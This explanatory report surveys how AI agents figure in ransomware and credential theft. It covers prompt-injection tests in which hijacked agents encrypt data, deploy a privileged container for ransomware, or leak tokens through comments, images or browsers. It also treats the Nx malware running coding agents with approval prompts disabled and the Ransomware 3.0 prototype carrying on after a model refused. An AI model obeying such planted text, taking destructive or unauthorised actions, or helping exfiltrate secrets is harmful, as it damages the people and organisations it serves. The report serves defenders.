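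OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 separately against attacks typed into the chat and attacks hidden in content that an agent reads, such as a support ticket. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of the typed attacks but 3.77% of the hidden ones. Terra failed on 3.32% of the hidden attacks and Luna on 2.94%. Luna was therefore the most resistant version in OpenAI's test, although it was the least resistant in Gray Swan's. Such rankings evidently depend a good deal on which attacks the testers use.

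TrendAI's exact ticket may well fail against the best of these models. Attacks do not always transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 that worked on the Qwen model but on none of the closed models they tried. However, a real attacker could try more than one ticket, and a company might keep an older or cheaper model for work as simple as sorting tickets. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, agrees that training has made such attacks much harder. After a trial in which some 6,000 attempts failed, he still advised against deploying any agent that could do irreversible damage if an attack succeeded.

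### Ransomware installed by an operations agent

The agent in TrendAI's test encrypted the data itself, while the agent in a test by the security company Straiker installed a program to do it. *Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) describes a fictional online coffee shop running on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that run programs in isolated containers. An operations agent built on Amazon's Bedrock service monitored the shop and repaired faults without asking anyone.

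The agent's monitoring data included failed logins, so the researchers sent a login request that was bound to fail, with a false monitoring record in the username field. The record contained a report that a monitoring component had stopped working, three invented but consistent signals as evidence, and a repair plan. The agent carried out the plan, which created a container with extensive control over its host server. The researchers used the container to reach the server and run ransomware.

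The ransomware used hybrid encryption, encrypting each application file with its own random 256-bit key and then encrypting that key with the researchers' public key. It also replaced the shop's website with a ransom page. The agent detected the outage and tried to fix it by restarting and redeploying the shop, but the ransomware checked for clean copies every three seconds and overwrote them. The agent had not restored the shop when the ransomware shut itself down after 20 minutes. The researchers had programmed that time limit, so it does not show how long such an attack could last.

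Arrucha writes that the encrypted files could not be recovered without the private key. But the agent's repairs kept restoring clean copies of the website's code, so at least that code had survived elsewhere. Companies normally store application code apart from the servers that run it. Any customer orders kept only on the affected server would have been harder to replace.

Conventional security software would have had more to detect here than in TrendAI's test, because an unfamiliar program ran on the server and changed files there. The cluster also let the agent create any kind of container, with no policy to block those with dangerous privileges. A cluster that rejected privileged containers would have stopped this attack even after the false record had deceived the agent, so Arrucha goes too far in claiming that every organisation running autonomous agents with access to infrastructure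 has the same pattern of weaknesses. Arrucha does not name the model or give the number of attempts, so the test shows that the whole sequence can work but not how reliably.

The researchers confined the ransomware to one section of the cluster. Arrucha warns that a real attacker could have looked for cloud credentials on the server and used them to encrypt the company's cloud storage as well.

### Codefinger and Amazon's storage encryption

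Criminals had already used stolen credentials to encrypt cloud storage without the help of an AI agent. In *Abusing AWS Native Services* (January 2025), Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, reported that a group it called Codefinger had attacked customers of S3, Amazon's file storage service. Halcyon had identified two victims.

The Codefinger group used access keys that had leaked or that customers had exposed publicly, which let it read and write the victims' files. Amazon S3 let customers supply their own encryption key with each request. Amazon's servers encrypted the file but did not keep the key, so anyone reading the file later had to supply it again. Codefinger generated a key, had S3 encrypt the victims' files with it, and kept the only copy. It set the files to be deleted within seven days and left ransom notes with a Bitcoin address. The notes warned that any change to the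 files or account permissions would end negotiations.

S3 discarded *K* after using it, so Codefinger did not need a public key to protect *K*. Amazon logged only an HMAC of *K*, a kind of fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct it.

AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* confirms that the attackers held valid credentials and exploited no flaw in the service. Amazon's staff noticed large numbers of copy operations that overwrote files with newly encrypted versions. Automatic countermeasures stopped a high percentage of the attempts, but AWS acknowledges that it can't reliably tell a criminal with valid credentials from the customer. A hijacked agent poses the same problem because its credentials are also valid.

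Halcyon reported that there was no known way to recover the data without paying. However, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025), an alert from the country's cybersecurity agency, says that victims who had turned on versioning, which keeps earlier copies of each file, could restore their data without the key that only Codefinger had.

Amazon has since made the encryption function harder to misuse. According to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*, an update in April 2026 turned off encryption with customer-supplied keys for all new storage buckets, the containers in which S3 keeps files, and for existing buckets in accounts that held no files encrypted this way. AWS's *Advanced notice* explains the change as a simplification, since few modern applications use the feature, and does not mention the attacks. Customers with permission to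 change a bucket's encryption settings can turn the feature back on, so an agent that only reads and writes files should not have that permission. The change does not stop someone from downloading files, encrypting them elsewhere and uploading the results over the originals.

Codefinger's method would suit a hijacked agent, because many agents already hold the storage permissions that the group had to steal. Neither Halcyon nor AWS reports a case of an agent using it.

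### What can happen to the key

These cases differ most in what became of the key. The table assumes that no clean copy of the data survives.

| What happens to the key | Who can recover the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program locks it with the attacker's public key and erases the original | Only the attacker | Straiker's test |
| The attacker keeps it, and the storage service records only a fingerprint | Only the attacker | Codefinger |
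| A copy remains in the victim's logs or stored messages | The attacker, and the victim if someone finds the copy in time | TrendAI's test |
| The program discards it without saving a copy | Nobody | The bookkeeper's agent that "secured" a folder and lost the key |

In the test that TrendAI published, the agent encrypted the email addresses with a passphrase, so anyone who finds the passphrase can decrypt them. Guessing it is unlikely to work, because the researchers' ticket contained a strong passphrase and pgcrypto is designed to make each guess slow to check. Park's first article on return-to-tool, published before that test, described the encrypted addresses as readable only by the attacker, which would be true if the agent had used a public key.

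If an agent generates *K* with one tool call and encrypts files with the next, its log may contain *K* in readable form. Encrypting *K* with a public key afterwards does not remove that copy. If the attacker overlooks the log, the victim may be able to recover the files without paying, which is a good reason to preserve the agent's records before restarting or reinstalling anything. The log is also a security risk even when there is no attack, because anyone who can read it can see the keys and passwords in it.

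### Finding the passphrase in the logs

The passphrase in TrendAI's test entered the database twice, first in the text of the ticket and then in the command that encrypted the addresses. An investigator can look for either copy, but TrendAI expects an attacker to delete or edit the ticket after the encryption.

PostgreSQL's server log could contain a copy of the command, but PostgreSQL's manual states that the logging of command text is off by default. An administrator can turn it on for all commands or only for those that change data, and either setting would capture the bulk update. The manual warns that logged commands may contain plaintext passwords, and *All Your GUCs in a Row*, The Build's series on PostgreSQL settings, confirms that PostgreSQL does not remove such values from the text. Some programs send values separately from the command, and PostgreSQL logs those too unless an administrator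 has set it to shorten or omit them.

Even a server that doesn't log every command may log slow ones. To find performance problems, many administrators have PostgreSQL record the text of any command that runs longer than a set time. Encrypting every row of a large customer table takes a while, especially because pgcrypto derives the key from the passphrase again for each value, so the command might appear in that log.

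The agent's transcript is another possible source, because it contains the commands the agent sent, including any passphrase written in them, if the agent's software saves its tool calls in full. TrendAI advises organisations to configure this logging themselves rather than assume that the tool servers between the agent and the database already do it.

TrendAI also suggests checking PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, where the database records each change before altering its main files so that it can recover after a crash. Rouhaud, who used such a log to recover a customer's lost data, explains in *Extracting SQL from WAL?* (2023) that its records contain the changed data but nothing about the commands that produced it. TrendAI's reason for checking the log, that it preserves commands word for word, is therefore wrong. For the bulk update, the log would contain the new ciphertext but not the passphrase.

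The passphrase in the ticket could still be recovered from the write-ahead log. When the attacker submitted the ticket, the database stored its description as a new row, and the log recorded the row's contents. Deleting the ticket later would not remove that record. Extracting such records takes expertise. Rouhaud had to modify one of PostgreSQL's tools, and needed a surviving copy of the database's files to identify which table each record belonged to. The log may also contain customers' addresses from when they first signed up, so some of these might be recoverable without the passphrase.

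An investigator has limited time to do this. According to TrendAI, managed database services usually archive the write-ahead log for several days. On a self-hosted server, archiving is off by default, and a busy database may overwrite the log within minutes or hours. If the attacker has also deleted the ticket and nobody logged the commands or the agent's tool calls, the passphrase may be gone from the victim's systems.

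None of these records would help if the attacker had used a public key. The ticket, the command and the agent's transcript would contain only the public key, which cannot decrypt the data. PostgreSQL would have generated a random key for each address internally and stored it only after encrypting it with the public key.

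## How credentials are stolen through an agent

Stealing credentials through an agent takes less access than encrypting data, because the agent only needs permission to read the credentials, not to overwrite them.

### Where an agent meets secrets

A coding agent usually runs under the developer's account, so it can read most of what the developer can. This includes environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts and often contain keys for databases and cloud services. It also includes configuration files, where command-line tools save their keys so that the developer doesn't have to log in each time.

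An agent that works in its user's browser can act on every site where the user is logged in. After a login, the site gives the browser a session token, which the browser sends with each later request instead of the password. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026), a report on research by the cloud security company Wiz, describes stolen tokens as a shortcut around multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. The site issues the token after the user has passed that check, so a thief who uses the token doesn't have to pass it.

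Databases may contain many people's credentials, such as customers' login tokens. Secrets also build up in the agent's memory. According to Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, an attacker might find passwords, tokens and API keys (which programs use to call a service) in past conversations, uploaded files and anything a user has asked the system to remember. A password that a user pasted into a chat and forgot about can still be in the agent's history.

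The agent has its own keys for the company that provides its model and for each service it connects to. It may also come across credentials that nobody meant to give it, and use them even when there is no attacker.

### The read and the way out

To steal a credential through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read it and then put it somewhere the attacker can see. Blocking either step stops the theft, for example by denying the agent access to a table of tokens or by letting it write only to a page that outsiders can't read. But a hijacked agent that can't send a credential out might still use it, if the agent can reach the service it unlocks.

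*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A thief can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send out the private data. An email assistant that can read and send messages has all three capabilities. So did a connector for GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. It let an agent open private code repositories, read public bug reports (which anyone can write), and publish proposed changes.

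Willison considers the ways an agent can leak data almost limitless. It can request a web page, load an image or offer the user a link to click. Software companies have fixed most of the leaks that researchers reported, usually by blocking the route the data took. This works when one company controls the whole product, but a user who combines tools from different makers may reopen such a route without noticing.

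The third capability, outward communication, includes writing to any place the attacker can read, even one inside the system, so an agent can have it without internet access. In TrendAI's passport test, the stolen data leaked through the bank's own confirmation page. The trifecta covers only leaks. In TrendAI's other test, the agent that encrypted a customer table needed untrusted text and write permission, but no outward communication.

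### Tokens in a customer comment

The third TrendAI test also began with a support ticket. An agent read tickets from a PostgreSQL database and wrote its replies to a comments table, which customers could see on the support site. The same database had a table of login tokens, session tokens and API keys that the agent's account could read but customers could not. The agent reached the database through a connector that was supposed to give read-only access. People had downloaded it more than 100,000 times from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software.

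The researchers worded their ticket like an internal procedure. In response, the agent made two database calls. The first read every token, and the second wrote them all into a comment on the ticket. The attacker could then open the support page and copy them.

The second call should have failed because the connector put the database into read-only mode before each request. But the connector then passed on whatever text the agent had written. PostgreSQL accepts several commands in one message, so the agent's text could end read-only mode and make a change. If the agent's database account had lacked permission to write, PostgreSQL would have rejected the change regardless of the text.

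The connector was based on example code from Anthropic that was officially obsolete by July 2025. Datadog, a monitoring company, disclosed the flaw in August 2025, but the vulnerable package was still on Docker Hub when TrendAI reported it to Docker on 28 January 2026. Docker confirmed the finding two days later and then removed the package.

A flaw that seems harmless while only trusted staff write queries becomes serious when a stranger's text can influence those queries. TrendAI makes this point, but it also argues that nobody could have exploited the connector's flaw before AI agents, because no person would type such a command into a read-only tool by accident. That argument is odd, because the connector exists to serve language models.

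Denying the agent access to the token table would have stopped the theft with little effect on its work, because it did not need the table to answer tickets. Repairing the connector alone would not have protected the tokens. The agent had to be able to post comments to answer customers, and it could have put tokens in those comments.

### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak attack uses an image to send data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search its user's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions worded as an ordinary business request. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. It follows the instructions and puts sensitive details from those documents into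 the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software automatically tries to load the image, it sends the details to the attacker's server. The employee has to use Copilot for the attack to work, but doesn't have to click on anything.

Microsoft had three safeguards against this. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, but the email's ordinary wording got past it. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The software also blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch content from other addresses. Park warns that lists of blocked sites have a similar weakness, because attackers can send data through a well-known site or one they have compromised.

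Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The company had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Copilot could have leaked anything the user could open, including any passwords in old emails.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused real data theft from a product in use. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. His list of such leaks goes back to ChatGPT in April 2023. EchoLeak had no known victim, so it was a demonstration rather than a theft. It is better evidence that several safeguards can fail together than that a new kind of attack had appeared.

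Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated against Google's Antigravity coding tool. PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that looked like a guide for programmers. The agent read the page, collected credentials and code from the developer's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious site in its browser.

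### The Nx attack

In the Nx attack of August 2025, malware already running on the victim's computer could give instructions to the victim's coding agent as if it were the user, so the attacker did not need to plant text in a web page or email. Teaching a model to ignore instructions in documents does not defend against this, because the request arrives through the channel the user normally uses.

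Nx is a toolkit for building software, with about six million installations a week. Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, that attackers exploited a flaw in Nx's automated checks to steal the token that authorised new releases. On 26 August they published malicious versions on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and these remained available for four hours. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says they were available for just over five hours and calls the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to look for and steal data.

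The malware used ordinary code to collect environment variables and the victim's GitHub and npm tokens. It also checked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started any it found with their approval prompts turned off, and asked them for a list of files that might contain secrets. It then published what it had collected in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive the data, but anyone else could download it too. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity*, GitHub disabled the repositories after about eight hours.

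The malware exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 different credentials that researchers confirmed as valid. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* shows that the AI search contributed little to this:

- Only about half of the victims had any of the AI tools installed.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and Gemini's restrictions on which folders it could open blocked almost a quarter of its searches.
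- In many other cases the agent searched only the folder that contained Nx, and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.
- The search succeeded in taking data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 different valid secrets in the 20,000 files it examined, most of them for AI services and cloud platforms.

The attacker also rewrote the request during the attack. One version presented the search as authorised security testing, and this wording led to refusals.

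In the Nx attack of August 2025, conventional code did most of the damage. It reliably finds a token in a known place, whereas a request to a model can fail at several points. Newer models than those used in the attack may be better at finding secrets and at recognising malicious requests. A model would be most useful to a thief for finding secrets that no fixed list covers, such as a password in the middle of someone's notes, but the attack provides little evidence of that benefit.

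### Malware that takes the agent's own keys

A thief can also copy an agent's keys without using the agent. Infostealers are programs that copy passwords, tokens and other valuable data from an infected computer and send them to a criminal. In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer had taken the files of someone's OpenClaw agent. The stolen files included a token for connecting to the agent, a private key that identified the user's device, and the agent's memory files.

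A thief could use the token to operate the agent remotely if the computer accepted connections from outside. The private key could let the thief pose as the victim's device. Hudson Rock thinks the memory files probably also contained private messages and calendar entries, which could help a thief impersonate the victim or guess what else was worth stealing.

The Hacker News (2026) links the malware used in this theft to Vidar, an infostealer that criminals have used since 2018. The theft was partly luck, because the malware had no component for OpenClaw and took files with certain extensions or from folders with certain names. Hudson Rock predicted that criminals would soon write components specifically for agents.

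By October, infostealers (programs that steal stored data) were taking credentials from AI coding assistants. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports findings by the security company Symantec on one such program, Aoki. Earlier versions took data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. New versions also took the stored keys and sessions of Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and GitHub Copilot, along with Amazon cloud credentials. *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) reports that Check Point Research identified an infostealer with similar targets in the same month. Check Point named it Aokigahara, and the similar names suggest that it may be the same program.

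Almost every day, the security company Gen Digital has found another infostealer that targets data from AI agents. InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* ("A password is no longer needed", 2026) reports that the security company SpyCloud has counted more than 130,000 computers infected since August with WardenStealer, which takes tokens for Claude Code and Codex. Many of those computers may have had no agent installed.

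Keys for AI services are still a small part of what criminals take. In the Wiz data that IntelFusions reports, Amazon cloud credentials made up 46% of stolen secrets, Google Cloud 13%, GitHub tokens about 10% and AI platforms about 5%. But the first three categories also matter to people who use agents, because coding agents often work with cloud and GitHub credentials.

Some criminals disguise malware as an add-on for programmers. *Fifteen JetBrains Marketplace Plugins Steal API Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) describes such add-ons, which the company Aikido Security found in a marketplace for programming tools. At the end of November, Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026) reported on fake skills and plugins for Anthropic's coding agent.

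TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a slower method that the company Zenity Labs discovered. Attackers copied existing skills and added the credential-stealing code later, so a scan of the first version would have found nothing wrong. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, but this doesn't show how many people lost credentials.

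### Infostealers and hijacked agents compared

An infostealer has to run on the victim's computer, where security software may detect it. It looks in places its author chose in advance, then usually sends the files to a server the criminal controls. A hijacked agent doesn't have to run on the victim's computer or look only in places chosen in advance, and it can reach secrets stored elsewhere, such as the tokens in a company database.

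Infostealers are much easier to use on a large scale than hijacked agents. A criminal can rent an infostealer for as little as a few hundred dollars a month and run the same program on thousands of computers. Text planted to hijack an agent has to suit that agent's task and tools, and the model may not follow it. For a criminal who only wants keys from developers' laptops, an infostealer is probably still the better choice. Hijacking an agent makes more sense when the secrets are in a system that the criminal can't infect but can send text to.

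### What one stolen key can open

A thief can use a stolen access key from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it, and the damage depends on what the key gives access to. When someone encrypts a folder, the owner soon notices and can restore the files from a backup, but a backup doesn't help against a stolen key.

The Nx attack shows how one set of stolen credentials can expose a larger set. More than a day after GitHub had taken down the repositories of stolen secrets, almost 90% of the GitHub tokens in them still worked. Someone used these tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. More than 700 of the repositories belonged to one organisation. Wiz found thousands of valid credentials in the newly public code.

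In May 2026, an attacker got into GitHub itself, starting with a token stolen from one developer's computer. *Nx Console v18.95.0 Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026) traces the attack to 11 May, when a contributor to Nx installed a malicious package from another project. The package copied the contributor's GitHub token, and the attacker then worked undetected in the Nx repositories for seven days. On 18 May the attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for the programming tool VS Code. This version collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the contents of any open session of the password manager 1Password.

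The add-on was available for about 11 minutes on Microsoft's marketplace and 36 minutes on another. Microsoft counted 28 installations, but the project's data showed about 6,000 activations, and Hsu could not yet explain the difference. One copy was on a GitHub employee's device. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) reports that GitHub detected the resulting intrusion the same day. The attacker had gained access to about 3,800 internal repositories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*. The security company Corgea (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP offered the data for sale for at least $50,000.

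Hsu describes no AI agent in this chain of thefts, but the first token belonged to GitHub's command-line tool, which a coding agent on a developer's computer can often use too. An attacker who got that token from an agent could have done the same things with it.

A key for an AI service is also worth money. Symantec compares it to payment card data, because a thief can resell it or run up charges on the victim's account, a practice called LLMjacking. Sysdig, another security company, estimates that in the worst case this could cost a business more than $46,000 a day. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (Arntz, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that thieves were using up Claude users' paid allowances with stolen session cookies, the files in which a browser keeps session tokens. Unlike a card number, a key for an AI service may also give access to the developer's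 code, cloud services and release systems.

Many agents have broad, long-lasting access, so their keys are more likely to be worth stealing. But a key that opens a single test database or expires within an hour may be of little use to a thief. Such a key can be worth less than an encrypted folder, which could contain the only copy of a company's designs.

Someone who stole an agent's storage key could encrypt the owner's cloud files from another computer, as Codefinger did, and shutting down the agent would not stop them. Data theft can also lead directly to extortion. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code in a campaign that combined data theft and extortion.

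## Malware that asks a language model what to do: the Ransomware 3.0 experiment

In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET had found versions for Windows and Linux on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check. PromptLock sent prewritten requests to a language model and ran the scripts that came back, instead of carrying finished malicious code. ESET had not seen it in any attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

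The program turned out to be a research prototype. According to *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, a notice from NYU's Tandon engineering school, ESET learned two days after its announcement that the program came from Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at the school, and his colleagues. On 3 September ESET updated its announcement to acknowledge that the samples closely resembled the prototype in the *Ransomware 3.0* paper. ESET still calls the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is fair if the term includes prototypes that were never used against victims.

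### The four phases

The name Ransomware 3.0 refers to two earlier generations, one that encrypted data and one that also stole it. In the version that Raz and colleagues built, the program on the victim's machine carries a public key along with its requests, and it can run code straight from memory. A model does the rest in four phases:

1. **Survey.** The model writes code that identifies the machine and lists the user's files.
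2. **Selection.** The model picks out the files that look sensitive from that list, then writes code to read them.
3. **Action.** The model decides whether to encrypt the chosen files, copy them out or delete them, and writes the code to do it.
4. **Ransom note.** The model writes a note that addresses the victim and mentions the files.

After each piece of code runs, the program sends the result back to the model. If the model classifies the run as a failure, it outputs a description of the fault and a new attempt. This loop makes the prototype a simple AI agent, although the researchers fixed the order of the phases in advance.

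The program does some of the work without the model. It encrypts each file key with the attacker's public key, so the hybrid encryption doesn't depend on a model handling keys properly. The request for encryption code includes an outline of the cipher, and the program has its own code for copying files out if the model's code fails.

The researchers ran the models on a separate server, so the program needed a working connection to it throughout the attack. ESET described the model as running locally, but the machines in the experiment had too little memory for that. They had 4 or 8 gigabytes, and the smaller of the two models takes up about 14.

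### What the prototype left out

The experiment covered only the middle of a ransomware attack. It began with the program already running on the victim's machine. Raz and colleagues built nothing to break in, gain further permissions, spread to other computers or hide from security software. They also left out negotiating with the victim and collecting the payment.

### The experiment

The researchers used three kinds of machine: a Windows personal computer, a company's Linux server, and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that stood in for an industrial controller. They prepared ten sets of files for each, 30 in all. Each set contained 200 to 500 files, ten of them sensitive, such as tax returns, password lists or cloud access keys.

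The experiment used two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and run. The researchers avoided commercial services because the providers block requests related to ransomware and suspend the accounts that send them.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each step succeeded. The attack row shows how often the malware copied files off the personal computer, encrypted files on the server and deleted files on the controller.

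| Step | Larger model, PC | Larger model, server | Larger model, controller | Smaller model, PC | Smaller model, server | Smaller model, controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the machine | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| List the files | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pick sensitive files | 100 | 90 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Read their contents | 20 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
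| Choose an attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Carry out the attack | 70 | 90 | 100 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Write the ransom note | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each percentage comes from ten runs, so a gap of 10 or 20 points between two models may be due to chance. Exfiltration was the least reliable of the three attacks, with success rates of 70% and 50% for the two models. The paper's text gives an average of 65%, which doesn't match its table. In one server run, the smaller model chose to copy the files out as well as encrypt them.

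The share of sensitive files found is a more useful measure than the table's success rate for this step, which makes the models look better than they were. The paper defines success as finding all ten files. The larger model found 69% of the sensitive files and the smaller one 63%. On the controller, the larger model found only 48%, yet the table lists every one of its runs there as a success.

Both models did much better on the personal computer and the server, where they found between 72% and 83% of the files. Raz and colleagues suggest that private information is easy to recognise, whereas the important files on a controller often hold settings that keep a machine working. A model may have to read such a file to tell that it matters. Each model chose files from a list of names, and the names in the test were descriptive. The models might do worse on a real computer, where an important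 file could be called "draft 3".

The attack reached 96% of the files on the larger model's list and 90% of those on the smaller model's, so the program encrypted, copied or deleted an average of roughly six of the ten sensitive files per run. It also left fewer traces because it attacked a few chosen files instead of the whole disk.

### Encryption that the attacker can't undo

The encryption success rate counts every run in which the code worked through the files, even if it encrypted them incorrectly. The larger model wrote the cipher correctly every time, but the smaller one did so in only one of its eight working runs. In the other seven it made small mistakes, such as reversing the order of bytes, so a standard decryption program would not have restored the files even with the right key.

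Raz and colleagues point out that the attacker could write a matching decryption program for most of these mistakes. But the models never produced the same code twice, so the attacker would have to know which mistake was in each victim's copy. The prototype can send its generated code to the attacker's server, and a criminal who did not keep that code might be unable to decrypt the files of a victim who paid.

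In rare cases, a mistake could make the encryption easy to break. It could also make the files impossible to recover, in which case the malware would be an accidental wiper.

### Seventy cents a run

A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Raz and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5, and almost nothing with a smaller open-weight model. They say ransomware gangs had come to prefer large targets, and that the average payout had passed $2 million by 2025. Cheap, automatic attacks could make smaller victims worth attacking too.

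The experiment only partly supports this. Conventional ransomware also costs almost nothing to run once somebody has written it. The expensive part is paying the people who break in, move through the victim's network and negotiate, and the prototype replaces none of them. It could save a criminal the work of writing malware and sorting through stolen files. Attacks would become much cheaper only if agents could also break in, move through the network and negotiate.

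### When the model refused

The smaller model rarely refused to write code that would open the sensitive files and print their contents, but the larger model often did, so that step succeeded in only 10% to 40% of the larger model's runs.

Raz and colleagues looked closely at one such run, on the company server. The larger model refused to write the code on the grounds that it would help someone take private data. The program carried on with a list from the previous step, in which the same model had correctly identified nine of the ten sensitive files. The model then chose encryption and wrote code that encrypted all nine. The refusal's only effect was a less personal ransom note, because nobody had read the files.

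A refusal stops an attack only if later steps depend on the refused one. In the Ransomware 3.0 experiment, the attack depended on the encryption code, but encrypting files is an ordinary task, and the model never saw the plan behind the request. The model also has to keep refusing if the program repeats the request. The larger model often needed several attempts at the deletion code before it produced something usable.

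Malware outside the laboratory presents the same difficulty. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that appeared in September 2025. It prompts Google's Gemini model for a short piece of code that downloads and runs another file, then uses that code to install more malware. Google acknowledges that the request would probably not seem malicious to someone who didn't know where it came from.

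Unlike the model, a provider can compare all the requests from one account. A survey of a computer, a search for sensitive files and a request for encryption code are much more suspicious when they arrive within two minutes of each other. The provider can then close the account, as Google did with the operators of Xanthorox. The sellers of this toolkit advertised it to criminals as a custom model, but it relied on commercial models, including Gemini. A provider cannot withdraw an open-weight model once a criminal has downloaded it.

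Evidence from real attackers suggests that refusals alone are a weak barrier. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, a study of material that attackers left behind, found that most of these attackers could get models to comply without sophisticated techniques. But Google reports that Gemini did not comply when a Chinese group tried to build capabilities that its policies forbid.

### How well the results hold up in late 2026

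The smaller model's mistakes with the cipher are the result most likely to be out of date. Both models date from 2025, and models of all sizes have since become much better at programming. A criminal today could use a stronger open-weight model, so the experiment probably shows the minimum that such malware can now do on a machine it has already infected.

The finding that code differs from run to run has held up with a newer model. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026) measured this variation in attack code written by models. According to *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026), the study used Lua, the NYU prototype's programming language, and found Claude Opus 4.6 highly effective at producing new variants. Opus 4.6 is a commercial model, a kind that Raz and colleagues had expected to be unavailable for such work.

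Agents have also begun to do some of what the prototype left out. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google found an attack framework exploiting known software flaws without human input. Ransomware cases include JADEPUFFER, which *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) covered in July, and an attack on European schools that *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) attributes partly to a person and partly to an agent.

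The success rates do not predict how often real attacks would succeed, because the researchers gave the program its initial access and did not try to get past security software. The refusal rates do not apply to current models, which have been trained differently. The finding that the attack continued after a refusal still applies, because this resulted from the program's design.

### Malware that calls a model while running

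Before Raz and colleagues' experiment, the security company HYAS had demonstrated malware that recorded keystrokes and had ChatGPT write some of its functions while it ran. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) describes the demonstration, but HYAS did not publish measurements of how well the malware worked.

State-backed hackers were using the technique before ESET announced PromptLock. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the Russian state-backed group APT28 deployed malware against Ukraine in June 2025 that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL and Ukraine's computer emergency response team calls LAMEHUG. The malware posed as an image generator while it prompted an open-weight model, hosted on Hugging Face, to write commands for collecting details of the computer and copying the user's documents. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the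 attackers. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The model's contribution was modest, since commands like these are short and APT28 could have written them in advance.

Google also lists QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer, as active in real operations. Google's description of it matches the malware in the Nx attack, which used the victims' own coding agents to look for secrets.

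PROMPTFLUX, which Google also found in June 2025, was less finished. It was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, and one version requested a complete rewrite every hour. But the developer had switched off the function that would have installed the new code, and Google saw no sign that the program could compromise a computer. Its file names suggested that the developer was after money.

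The model has more control in PROMPTSPY, Android malware that ESET discovered. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how it works. The program sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the screen. Gemini returns the taps and swipes that should achieve the goal, and the program performs them as if the phone's owner had touched the screen. It can also record the owner's PIN or unlock pattern and use it to get back into the phone. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store and disabled the assets connected with it.

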